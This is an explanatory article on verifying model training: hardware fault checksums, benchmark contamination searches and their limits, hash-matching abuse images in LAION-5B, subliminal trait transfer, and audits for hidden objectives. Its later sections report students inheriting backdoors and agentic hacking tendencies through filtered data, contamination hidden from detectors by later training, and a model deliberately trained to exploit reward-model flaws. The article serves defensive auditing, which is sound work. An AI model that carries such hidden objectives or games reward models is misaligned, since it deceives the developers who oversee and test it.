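AEGIS first checks work that the GPU already does twice. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later in the same step. AEGIS keeps a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents, but it can't catch a fault that produces the same wrong answer both times. Lei and colleagues report that every incident they saw was intermittent. This may partly reflect what their method can detect, since some of the GPUs studied by Zheng and colleagues failed on every replay.

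The other method is a checksum for matrix multiplication. For matrices *A* and *B*, and a column of ones written **1**,

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**)

When a chip multiplies matrix *A* by matrix *B*, the row totals of the product must equal *A* times the row totals of *B*. For example, if a row of *A* is (1, 2) and the rows of *B* are (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product's row is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a faulty chip returns 23 instead of 22, the product's row adds up to 42, and the mismatch reveals the error. For large matrices, this check needs far fewer calculations than the multiplication itself.

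Rounding makes this check nearly useless, because modern training stores numbers with only two or three significant digits, so the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Lei and colleagues avoid most of this rounding error by adding up the product inside the GPU before it rounds the results for storage. This raised the detection rate for small planted errors from zero to 98%. Checksums taken from the rounded results matched that rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large.

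A similar identity can help catch errors in *attention*, the part of a language model that combines information from different fragments of text. For each fragment, the model takes a weighted average over other fragments, with weights that add up to 1. When training works backwards through this average, it divides each fragment's gradient in the same proportions, so the total gradient going in must equal the total coming out. A fault in the weights will usually make these totals differ.

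In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, partly because it ran the checksums on a sample of the operations. In a separate test on eight GPUs already known to be faulty, it caught all eight over ten runs each, while the manufacturer's diagnostics caught two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diagnostics, because all eight GPUs had passed stress tests before joining the cluster. No single method in AEGIS caught all eight. Other checks later found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed because the error occurred in a part of the model it doesn't cover.

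### When two programs run the same model

Reinforcement learning often uses one program, such as vLLM, to generate the model's attempts quickly, and another to calculate the probability of each token and update the weights. Both programs load the same weights, so they should give each token the same probability. But the probabilities usually differ a little, even when neither program has a bug, because the programs may add numbers in different orders or round them differently.

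Small differences in probability add up over a long solution. Suppose a model writes a solution of 10,000 fragments, and the generation software and the training program assign each fragment probabilities that differ by about 1%, in random directions. Most of the differences cancel, but the logarithms of the two programs' probabilities for the whole solution still typically differ by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. One program then rates the solution about 2.7 times as probable as the other does. The basic training formula assumes that solutions appear as often as the training program's probabilities imply. If the generation software produces some solutions more often than that, they get too much weight in the update.

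The invariant here is that, before any update, the ratio

probability in the training program / probability in the generation software

equals 1 for every fragment. Exact equality rarely holds, so the team has to choose a tolerance, and a fault smaller than the tolerance will pass. Logging the ratio is still worthwhile. If the generation software kept using old weights because a copying step had failed, the ratio would drift further from 1 as training went on, which rounding alone would not explain. Some teams correct the update by multiplying each fragment's contribution by this ratio, usually with a cap. The correction helps with rounding but can also make a copying fault less obvious, so they should log the ratio before applying it.

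### Faults that break no invariant

All these checks compare parts of a computation with each other or with another run, so they can't detect a fault that leaves everything in agreement. Suppose a team trains a model on pairs of replies, and a script swaps the two columns so that the worse reply is labelled as the better one. The program computes every update correctly. The copies on different GPUs match, a replay gives the same result on any hardware, and the loss falls as the model learns to prefer worse replies. Anthropic's missing dataset and the reasoning exposed to graders were both faults of this kind.

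Some data faults break a relation if they happen inside the program. One of the errors TrainCheck caught was in a program that passed on only the first item of each batch, so fewer items came out than went in. If the missing items had never been in the file, the two counts would have matched.

Invariants learned from examples can also include the examples' mistakes. The TRL bug described earlier was in the library itself, so any example that used the affected code would have computed the same wrong average. TrainCheck would probably have found nothing unusual in a new run with the same error.

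To catch wrong data, a team can pause training just before an update, turn the batch back into readable text, and give a few dozen examples, with their labels or rewards, to someone who knows what the model is supposed to learn. If two columns had been swapped, that person would probably notice within the first few examples.

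## Checking that forbidden material was left out

Reading a few dozen examples can reveal a swapped column, because every example has the fault. It is nearly useless for showing that the data contains no forbidden material, such as illegal images or questions that will later be used to test the model. The presence of test material in training data is called *contamination*. Four of the language models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained on 22 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 140,000 years to read them all.

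A claim that forbidden material is absent has to be based on a search, and the kind of search depends on whether the searcher has the data, a list of fingerprints of forbidden items, or only the finished model.

### Searching the data for copies

The usual search breaks each test question into overlapping sequences of *n* words, called *n-grams*, and looks for the same sequences in the training documents. For example, the invented question "A farmer has 12 sheep and sells 5 of them at the market" has 13 words, so it contains nine five-word sequences and six eight-word ones.

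| Text in the training data | Five-word sequences shared | Eight-word sequences shared |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| A farmer has 12 sheep and sells 5 of them to a neighbour | 6 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| A farmer has 12 sheep and sold 5 of them at the market | 4 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Of her dozen sheep, a farmer sold five at market | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Un fermier a 12 moutons et en vend 5 au marché | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

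Changing "sells" to "sold" stops all the eight-word sequences from matching, because each one includes that word. Shorter sequences are more likely to still match after a small edit, but they also match unrelated documents that happen to use a common phrase.

The K2-Horizon developers searched their training data for benchmark text by matching sequences of eight tokens. Their program stored a hash of every such sequence in the benchmarks and checked each training document against this index. When it found a match, it extended the match token by token and scored the overlap, counting rare sequences more than common ones. The developers deleted the 88,625 documents that scored 0.85 or higher. The most contaminated dataset had matches in 0.026% of its documents.

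*K2-Horizon* acknowledges two limits of the search. The search covered 208 benchmarks, but the developers deleted matches only for the 18 on which they report results. It also cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a collection of machine-translated training text, warns that translated test questions can still inflate scores. Its developers searched the English originals before a training experiment, which is easier than searching 36 translations, but they did not clean the collection they released.

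Another common method, MinHash, finds pairs of documents that are nearly the same. It estimates their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. For the original question and the "neighbour" version, the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. The program turns every sequence into a number with a random hash function and keeps each document's smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so the fraction of matches over 100 hash functions gives a good estimate without comparing the full texts. MinHash suits whole documents, but it can miss a test question quoted exactly in a long web page, because the similarity between the question and the page is close to zero.

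Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these methods miss. They searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, items that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then had a language model judge the training items closest to each question. Every problem in MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. All the standard methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

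The definition is broad, however. One of the MBPP duplicates was ordinary code for flattening a nested list, which is taught in most programming courses. A model that learned this from a tutorial has arguably just learned to program. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that training on such duplicates raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark but mostly not on related benchmarks. Their most striking result, a gain of 10 to 11 points at a realistic rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 items, was on a set of reasoning puzzles called MuSR. But they had found no natural duplicates of these puzzles and had to write their own.

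They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Simple matching finds exact copies easily, so the Olmo team had probably not used its search to check that data for ZebraLogic questions. The team has since fixed the error.

### Matching fingerprints of known images

Sometimes the searcher is not allowed to look at the material. LAION-5B is a public list of links to about 5.8 billion images, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse without viewing them.

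Thiel used two kinds of hash. A *cryptographic hash* changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A *perceptual hash* stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses an image, so it can also find altered copies. PhotoDNA is a service that compares perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Thiel sent it links to images already flagged as unsafe, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then looked for images that closely resembled the matches, which gave outside experts new candidates to verify.

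404 Media reports that a Stanford study of the LAION-5B dataset found 1,008 externally confirmed images of child sexual abuse. That is about one in 5.8 million, so a random sample would need around 17 million images for a 95% chance of including one. LAION withdrew its datasets after the study.

The count is a lower bound because confirmation removed false matches, while the search could still miss several kinds of image. According to IT World Canada, the study called its result a "significant undercount" because the hash databases were incomplete and many links no longer worked. Suppose a search finds 1,000 images, 70% of the links still work, and the database contains half of the illegal images. If nothing else went wrong, the true number would be 1,000/(0.7 × 0.5), or about 2,900. Nobody can make this correction for LAION-5B because the share of its illegal images that the databases contain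 is unknown.

### Canary strings

Outsiders can usually examine only the model. To help them, the makers of a benchmark can put a unique string of random characters, called a *canary string*, in every file. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data. If a model can still reproduce the string, its training data probably included at least one such document. The canary in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, ends in six hexadecimal digits. A model that reproduced the rest of the string but generated those digits at random would get them right about once in 17 million (16⁶) attempts.

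The practice began in 2022 with a benchmark called BIG-bench. *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists models that could reproduce its canary string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Reproducing the string doesn't prove that a model trained on the benchmark's questions, because people also quote the string in blog posts. Google chooses not to filter by canary and searches for the text of the questions instead. This search also catches copies without the string, but it may miss other material that authors marked for exclusion, so using both filters seems better.

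A canary can also be badly placed. AgentFairBench has the same string in its public files and its private questions. AgentFairBench would treat the string as a sign that the private questions had leaked if the model's developers had never had access to the public files. But that condition is hard to confirm, because copies of public files spread and developers rarely know everything in their web data. A separate string for the private questions would avoid the ambiguity.

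If a model can't reproduce a benchmark's canary string, the benchmark may still have been in the model's training data. Someone may have copied the questions without the string, or the model may not have memorised it.

### Prompting a model to recite

An auditor can also ask the model for the test material itself. OpenAI did this in February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose flawed tests it was auditing at the same time. It had become suspicious after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

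OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, accepted fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns to draw out details. After each turn, another model judged how much new task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

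All three models produced strong cases. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned details of its description and accepted fix, including a changed search pattern and the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about a missing username and described the correct fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.

The Claude example is less convincing. The model quoted a code comment and the lines below it word for word, but the accepted fix deleted those lines, which were part of the old code given to anyone attempting the task. Even the better examples don't show that a model was trained on the benchmark itself, because the fixes are also in the public projects the tasks came from. This distinction hardly matters for judging a score, since the model had seen the answer either way.

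OpenAI published examples of strong contamination but not the share of tasks affected. It ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, where strong contamination was much rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. This comparison makes it less likely that the judges labeled everything contaminated.

A model's failure to recite a document is weak evidence that the document was left out of its training data, because only certain prompts may work. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt drew out the secret, but a random selection of 256 prompts would have missed it in about 41% of those cases. GPT-5 searched more cleverly than random selection, but it also had vastly more possible prompts to search. A model can also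 benefit from a document without being able to recite it.

A model can sometimes complete a text word for word even if that text wasn't in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. After stricter filtering that also removed partial matches, the model could still complete about 1%. An auditor should therefore look for details that are unusual and impossible to infer from the prompt.

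### Membership inference

*Membership inference* looks for a weaker trace of a document, an unusually low loss. Training on a document makes its text more probable to the model, so a low loss suggests that the model trained on it. But a simple document has a low loss even if the model never trained on it, so a better method compares the loss with that of a *reference model* that did not train on the document.

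Many older studies tested these methods on documents from before and after a model's training cut-off. The two groups differ in topic and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that programs with no access to the model could tell the groups apart better than the best published methods.

Banaei and colleagues ran a much cleaner test by repeating the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with added documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then added one from each pair at random. The released model had trained on the same data in the same order without the added documents, so it was an almost ideal reference.

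A new document that the model had seen once scored higher than an unseen one 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without a reference model, the methods scored 52 to 57%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the ideal reference model correctly flagged 3.8% of seen ones. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998.

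Repetition makes detection much easier. When the model trained on a paper eight times, the test detected it 79% of the time at the same threshold, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Groups of documents are also easier to judge than single ones. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document from each pair.

Matching the comparison papers to the suspected ones is essential because training on many arXiv papers also raised the probability the model assigned to other arXiv papers. That general increase was 0.042 on a logarithmic scale, while training on a particular paper added a further 0.023 for that paper. An auditor who compared suspected arXiv papers with unrelated web pages could easily mistake the effect of training on similar papers for proof that the suspected ones were used.

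### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no matched documents. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to a test set's questions in different orders. If the model memorised the file as published, it should assign them a higher probability in their published order. The questions are the same in every order, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference.

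The auditor joins the questions into one text and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. This sum is the *log-likelihood*. The auditor then shuffles the questions *m* times, calculates the log-likelihood of each shuffled version, and counts the *k* versions that score higher than the published one. The p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

If two of 99 shuffles score higher than the published order, *p* is 3/100, or 0.03. If the model never saw the test set and the published order is random, that order is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it would be in the top three only 3% of the time.

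The smallest possible result is 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence would need a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the test set into *r* groups of neighbouring questions. Within each group, they subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then test whether the average difference is above zero:

*t* = average difference/(standard deviation of the differences/√*r*)

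For example, 50 groups with an average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2 give a *t* of 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.02. If the difference favours the published order in almost every group, the p-value can be tiny.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the questions was equally likely when the makers published the set. Numbering the questions or sorting them by topic breaks this assumption and can cause a false alarm, because a model may assign a higher probability to a sensible order even if it has never seen it. The version of the test that splits the questions into groups also assumes that the questions are independent draws from the same source, and it is accurate only with enough groups. Benchmark makers can ensure exchangeability by shuffling the questions before publication.

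This assumption fails in practice. The order test flagged 14 of the 57 subject files in the MMLU benchmark for at least one of two models that could not have trained on them. Oren and colleagues left those files out of their audit. Their table also has 35 tests of other benchmarks, so about two p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, each p-value would have to be below about 0.0014. The lowest, 0.001 for the model Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, is just below that threshold, and Oren and colleagues advise caution about it.

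The test has no guaranteed limit on how often it misses contamination. Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on data that included ten shuffled test sets. They detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times but none of the three that appeared once. Detection became fairly reliable at around four copies. The test will also miss questions that the developers paraphrased or reordered before training. It also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

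### How detectors do on newer models

A newer detector, CoDeC, puts other examples from the same dataset in front of a text. This usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text but can make it worse at predicting text it has memorised. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted this idea for models where only the output is available. On 11 open models, their method ranked a dataset from training above an unseen one 95% of the time, compared with 73% for prompting the model to recite. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, a weakness that also affected older membership tests.

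*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other detectors on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. In one experiment, CoDeC reported strong contamination for both the training and test portions of four datasets, although the models had been trained only on the training portions. A method can apparently detect training on similar text without being able to determine whether a particular file was included. Another detector worked well only when the auditor had unseen data very similar to the suspect data.

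Later training can hide contamination as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and then gave it reinforcement learning on clean data. All ten detectors they tested became less accurate after the reinforcement learning, but the model still scored 45.6% on the benchmarks, against 40.5% for a version not trained on the questions. They also contaminated a model that could already reason well, as the last step of its training, and most detectors did little better than guessing.

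Banaei and colleagues found a more durable trace, with 89% of the average effect remaining after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But they measured the probability of the exact text they had added, while the detectors in the other study scored answers the model wrote itself. An outside auditor who suspects contamination with worked solutions seldom has the exact text.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that provenance is still the best basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean. A developer who has the data can also plant copies, paraphrases and translations of test questions in it before searching. The share of each kind that the search finds gives readers some idea of how far to trust a result of "no matches found".

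## Finding traits that the data does not show

A search can find leaked test questions because their text is visible in the data. But data can also pass on a trait that no item in it displays. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, first posted in 2025, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picked up the preference. The researchers call this *subliminal learning*, the first model the *teacher*, and the second the *student*.

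A liking for owls is harmless, but students might acquire a serious fault in the same way, from data that had passed every filter.

### How a preference travels through numbers

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.
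2. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, and collected 30,000 replies.
3. A program threw out replies that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and they kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a copy of the original model on these replies, without the system prompt.
5. They asked this student to name its favourite animal.

They also trained a control student the same way, but on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt. The control matters because any fine-tuning can change a model's preferences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that data from a teacher without a preference also shifted how likely a student was to name a given animal.

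The effect varied by trait and by model. When the teacher's trait was admiration for Donald Trump, the student based on the Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But when the trait was a love of elephants, dogs or tigers, students named that animal less often than the control did. A third model, Ministral, barely acquired any of the traits.

Inspecting the numbers does little to reveal a trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists of numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. Filtering the data by its estimated influence on the student is not dependable either. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), students trained only on the least influential tokens sometimes acquired as much of the trait as students trained on random tokens.

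However, some signals that look hidden are only subtle. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a dataset of answers to ordinary questions from a teacher model with a preference for Catholicism. A language model had already removed every answer that seemed to refer to the religion, but about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer model rejected about half of a sample of the answers with such words, and only 2% of the others. When the researchers generated new answers and filtered them with the newer model, students trained on them named Catholicism about half as often. A team should therefore try a better filter before concluding that a signal is invisible.

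### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the teacher and the student need the same or closely matched base models. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights a short way from some starting point, and a student at that starting point takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs. The step can't take the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

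To see why, let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

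*d* · *s* = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction. The result is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to the outputs the student is copying.

For example, a model might have two weights and one output, with *d* = (1, 2) and *J* = (3, 1). The outputs differ by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so the student's weights change by η × 5 × (3, 1) = η(15, 5), and *d* · *s* is 15η + 10η = 25η. The output could be a digit in a list, and the same two weights could also affect which animal the model prefers. If the teacher got its trait from a training step that reduced some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss, or at least doesn't increase it.

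This guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from different weights. If its *J* is (−3, 1) and its output also differs from the teacher's by 5, its weights change by η(−15, 5). Then *d* · *s* is −5η, which is negative, so the student has moved away from the teacher while learning to copy it.

Real training takes thousands of steps, and the theorem covers only one. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the explanation still holds over many steps. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits and had three spare outputs that nobody trained. The student learned only to match those spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly. On about 78% of the steps, the update pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers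 removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the explanation in a small network, but using the removal as a remedy requires knowing the trait.

The theorem also explains little about the best-known language model experiments, in which a system prompt gave the teacher its trait without changing its weights, so there is no *d*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the prompt acts like a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar pattern. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found this effect in students whose teachers had such a pattern added directly, but not in students of prompted teachers. Nobody has settled how prompted teachers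 pass on the trait.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA. For each large table of weights *W*₀ in the model, LoRA leaves *W*₀ alone and learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

The *rank r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α scales the addition. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. A low rank therefore restricts how the model can change.

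In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported that subliminal learning was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen students named the wolf after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. The untrained model did so 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
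|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | The same | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen's default | "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |

At rank 32, removing the prompt cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%, and telling the model it was ChatGPT cut it to 19.9%. The 19.9% may be how often the model names wolves when told that it is ChatGPT, and is probably not a weaker form of the trait. The figures in that row hardly vary with rank, and students trained without any prompt gave similar ones. The last row shows that the effect can be much stronger than under the default prompt if the training and test prompts match.

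The claim about LoRA has not held up well. Feng and colleagues pointed out in November that the earlier comparison used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks acquired the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. But full fine-tuning also passed on the trait given enough data. With a million sequences from an owl-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the owl 86% of the time.

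They argue that any restriction on the student favours simple changes, and a liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. More varied data has a similar effect, because memorising it takes more capacity. Other restrictions also work, as this explanation implies. At rank 128 with 10,000 examples, students never named the cat, but a penalty on large weights raised the rate to 78%.

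One reason for caution about these figures is that, for each rank, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, whereas a developer would choose the rate that worked best on the intended task. When the researchers instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on unseen number lists, the cat and dolphin preferences still passed to low-rank students, but the owl and dog preferences hardly did at any rank.

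Learning rates may also explain some of the failures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found almost no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe tuned their settings for each model and got Llama students to name the target animal almost every time. Ministral's apparent immunity could have a similar cause.

The requirement for a shared base model also looks less strict. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher that had a preference for cats. The student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named it in 57 to 80% of its answers.

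In October, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that animal preferences pass through eight more kinds of task, including lists of names or minerals, news summaries and reasoning about everyday questions. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to numbers. The results do not bear on the dispute about LoRA, because they trained every student with LoRA at rank 8 on a single Qwen model. Students trained on written reasoning showed little preference until the test questions also asked for reasoning, which supports the claim about context.

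To determine whether ordinary training is at risk, researchers would have to fully fine-tune several models on large datasets, choose the learning rate by performance on the intended task, and test the models against controls under system prompts not used in training. Feng and colleagues showed that LoRA isn't necessary, but they tested their student models under the same default prompt used in training, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about prompts.

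The trait should also matter. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can acquire a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and a propensity to hack when acting as agents. It also reports that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. When Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment, the backdoor transferred best with LoRA at ranks 3 to 8 and did not transfer with full fine-tuning at any learning rate they tried.

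Low-rank students acquire traits readily, so a team can train a few of them on a suspect dataset as a fairly sensitive test that takes little compute, even if it plans to use full fine-tuning for the real model. If a trait appears in these students, the team has a reason to look more closely at the teacher.

### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Such a test still has to check for the right trait, and the student may acquire a different one from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". An auditor who tested only for emerald might miss this.

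Egan and colleagues propose STIFLE, a method that doesn't require a guess. It assumes that a teacher leaves the same trace in everything it writes, while different tasks teach different skills. The auditor has the suspect teacher generate datasets for several unrelated tasks, trains a separate copy of the base model on each, and records how the weights changed. The auditor then looks for the direction of change most consistent across the copies.

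Averaging the changes is not enough, because the skills usually change the weights more than the trait does. Suppose three copies moved by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it points mostly at the skill. STIFLE divides each average by the variance, which is 0.02 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill. The results are 50 and 0.56, and the estimate now points almost entirely at the trait. With real models, the same calculation is

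*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change, *S* records how the changes vary and vary together across datasets, and *û* is the estimated direction.

The method comes with a proof. Egan and colleagues define a direction's inconsistency as its variance divided by the square of its average. If the trait's inconsistency is at most *ρ*₁ and that of every shared skill is at least *ρ*₂, the share of the estimate that points away from the trait is at most about (*ρ*₁/*ρ*₂)². If the trait is ten times as consistent as any skill, that share is about 1%. The proof assumes that:

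- every dataset passes on the trait, in the same direction and more consistently than any skill
- datasets that teach more of a skill don't also pass on more of the trait
- the datasets differ enough that what is peculiar to each one cancels out in the average.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on nine animal preferences and ten tasks. For each animal, they calculated the direction from nine of the tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In every case, some strength of removal brought the preference back to the base model's level without harming performance on the task.

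To find out what an unknown direction means, the auditor exaggerates it and reads what the model writes. When Egan and colleagues subtracted roughly five to eight times as much as the student had learned, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Larger changes made it write gibberish.

Subtracting that much pushes the model in the opposite direction from its training, yet the model still talks about the animal. The topic may be easier to recover than the attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher given a hatred of cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a teacher given a love of cats (42%). An auditor who sees a topic appear should not assume that the teacher favoured it.

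Egan and colleagues call STIFLE a "screening procedure" because it always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. The most consistent change could be a harmless formatting habit. To learn how often this happens, a team would have to run STIFLE on teachers it has good reason to think are clean and see how suspicious the results look.

Finding nothing doesn't show that a teacher has no hidden traits either. A backdoor might appear in only some of the datasets, which would break the first assumption, and Egan and colleagues haven't tested a backdoor. They argue that a trait that passes on erratically is less dangerous because students won't reliably inherit it. That is reasonable for a general disposition but not for a backdoor, which needs to work only when somebody uses the trigger. A teacher that cheats on programming tasks could break the second assumption, since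 the datasets that teach the most programming might also teach the most cheating. The experiments also used the same system prompt to produce the trait in every dataset, which made the trait about as consistent as possible.

The method also requires a teacher that the auditor can query, so it can't be used on a single downloaded dataset. The *weight lens* from Amjith and colleagues requires only the weight change of one trained student, and finds the words that this change makes more likely. They trained students on 35 traits, from otters to polka dots, and the weight lens identified the trait of nearly every student. But all 35 traits can be put in a word or two, and a tendency such as hiding mistakes from users is unlikely to show up as a single word.

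### Searching a finished model for a planted objective

A broader audit checks whether a finished model pursues something its developers didn't intend. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a model to test whether such audits work.

Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots. According to the documents, these reward models gave high scores to certain odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

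Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its makers had planted, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The successful teams provoked revealing behaviour, searched the training data, and used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret.

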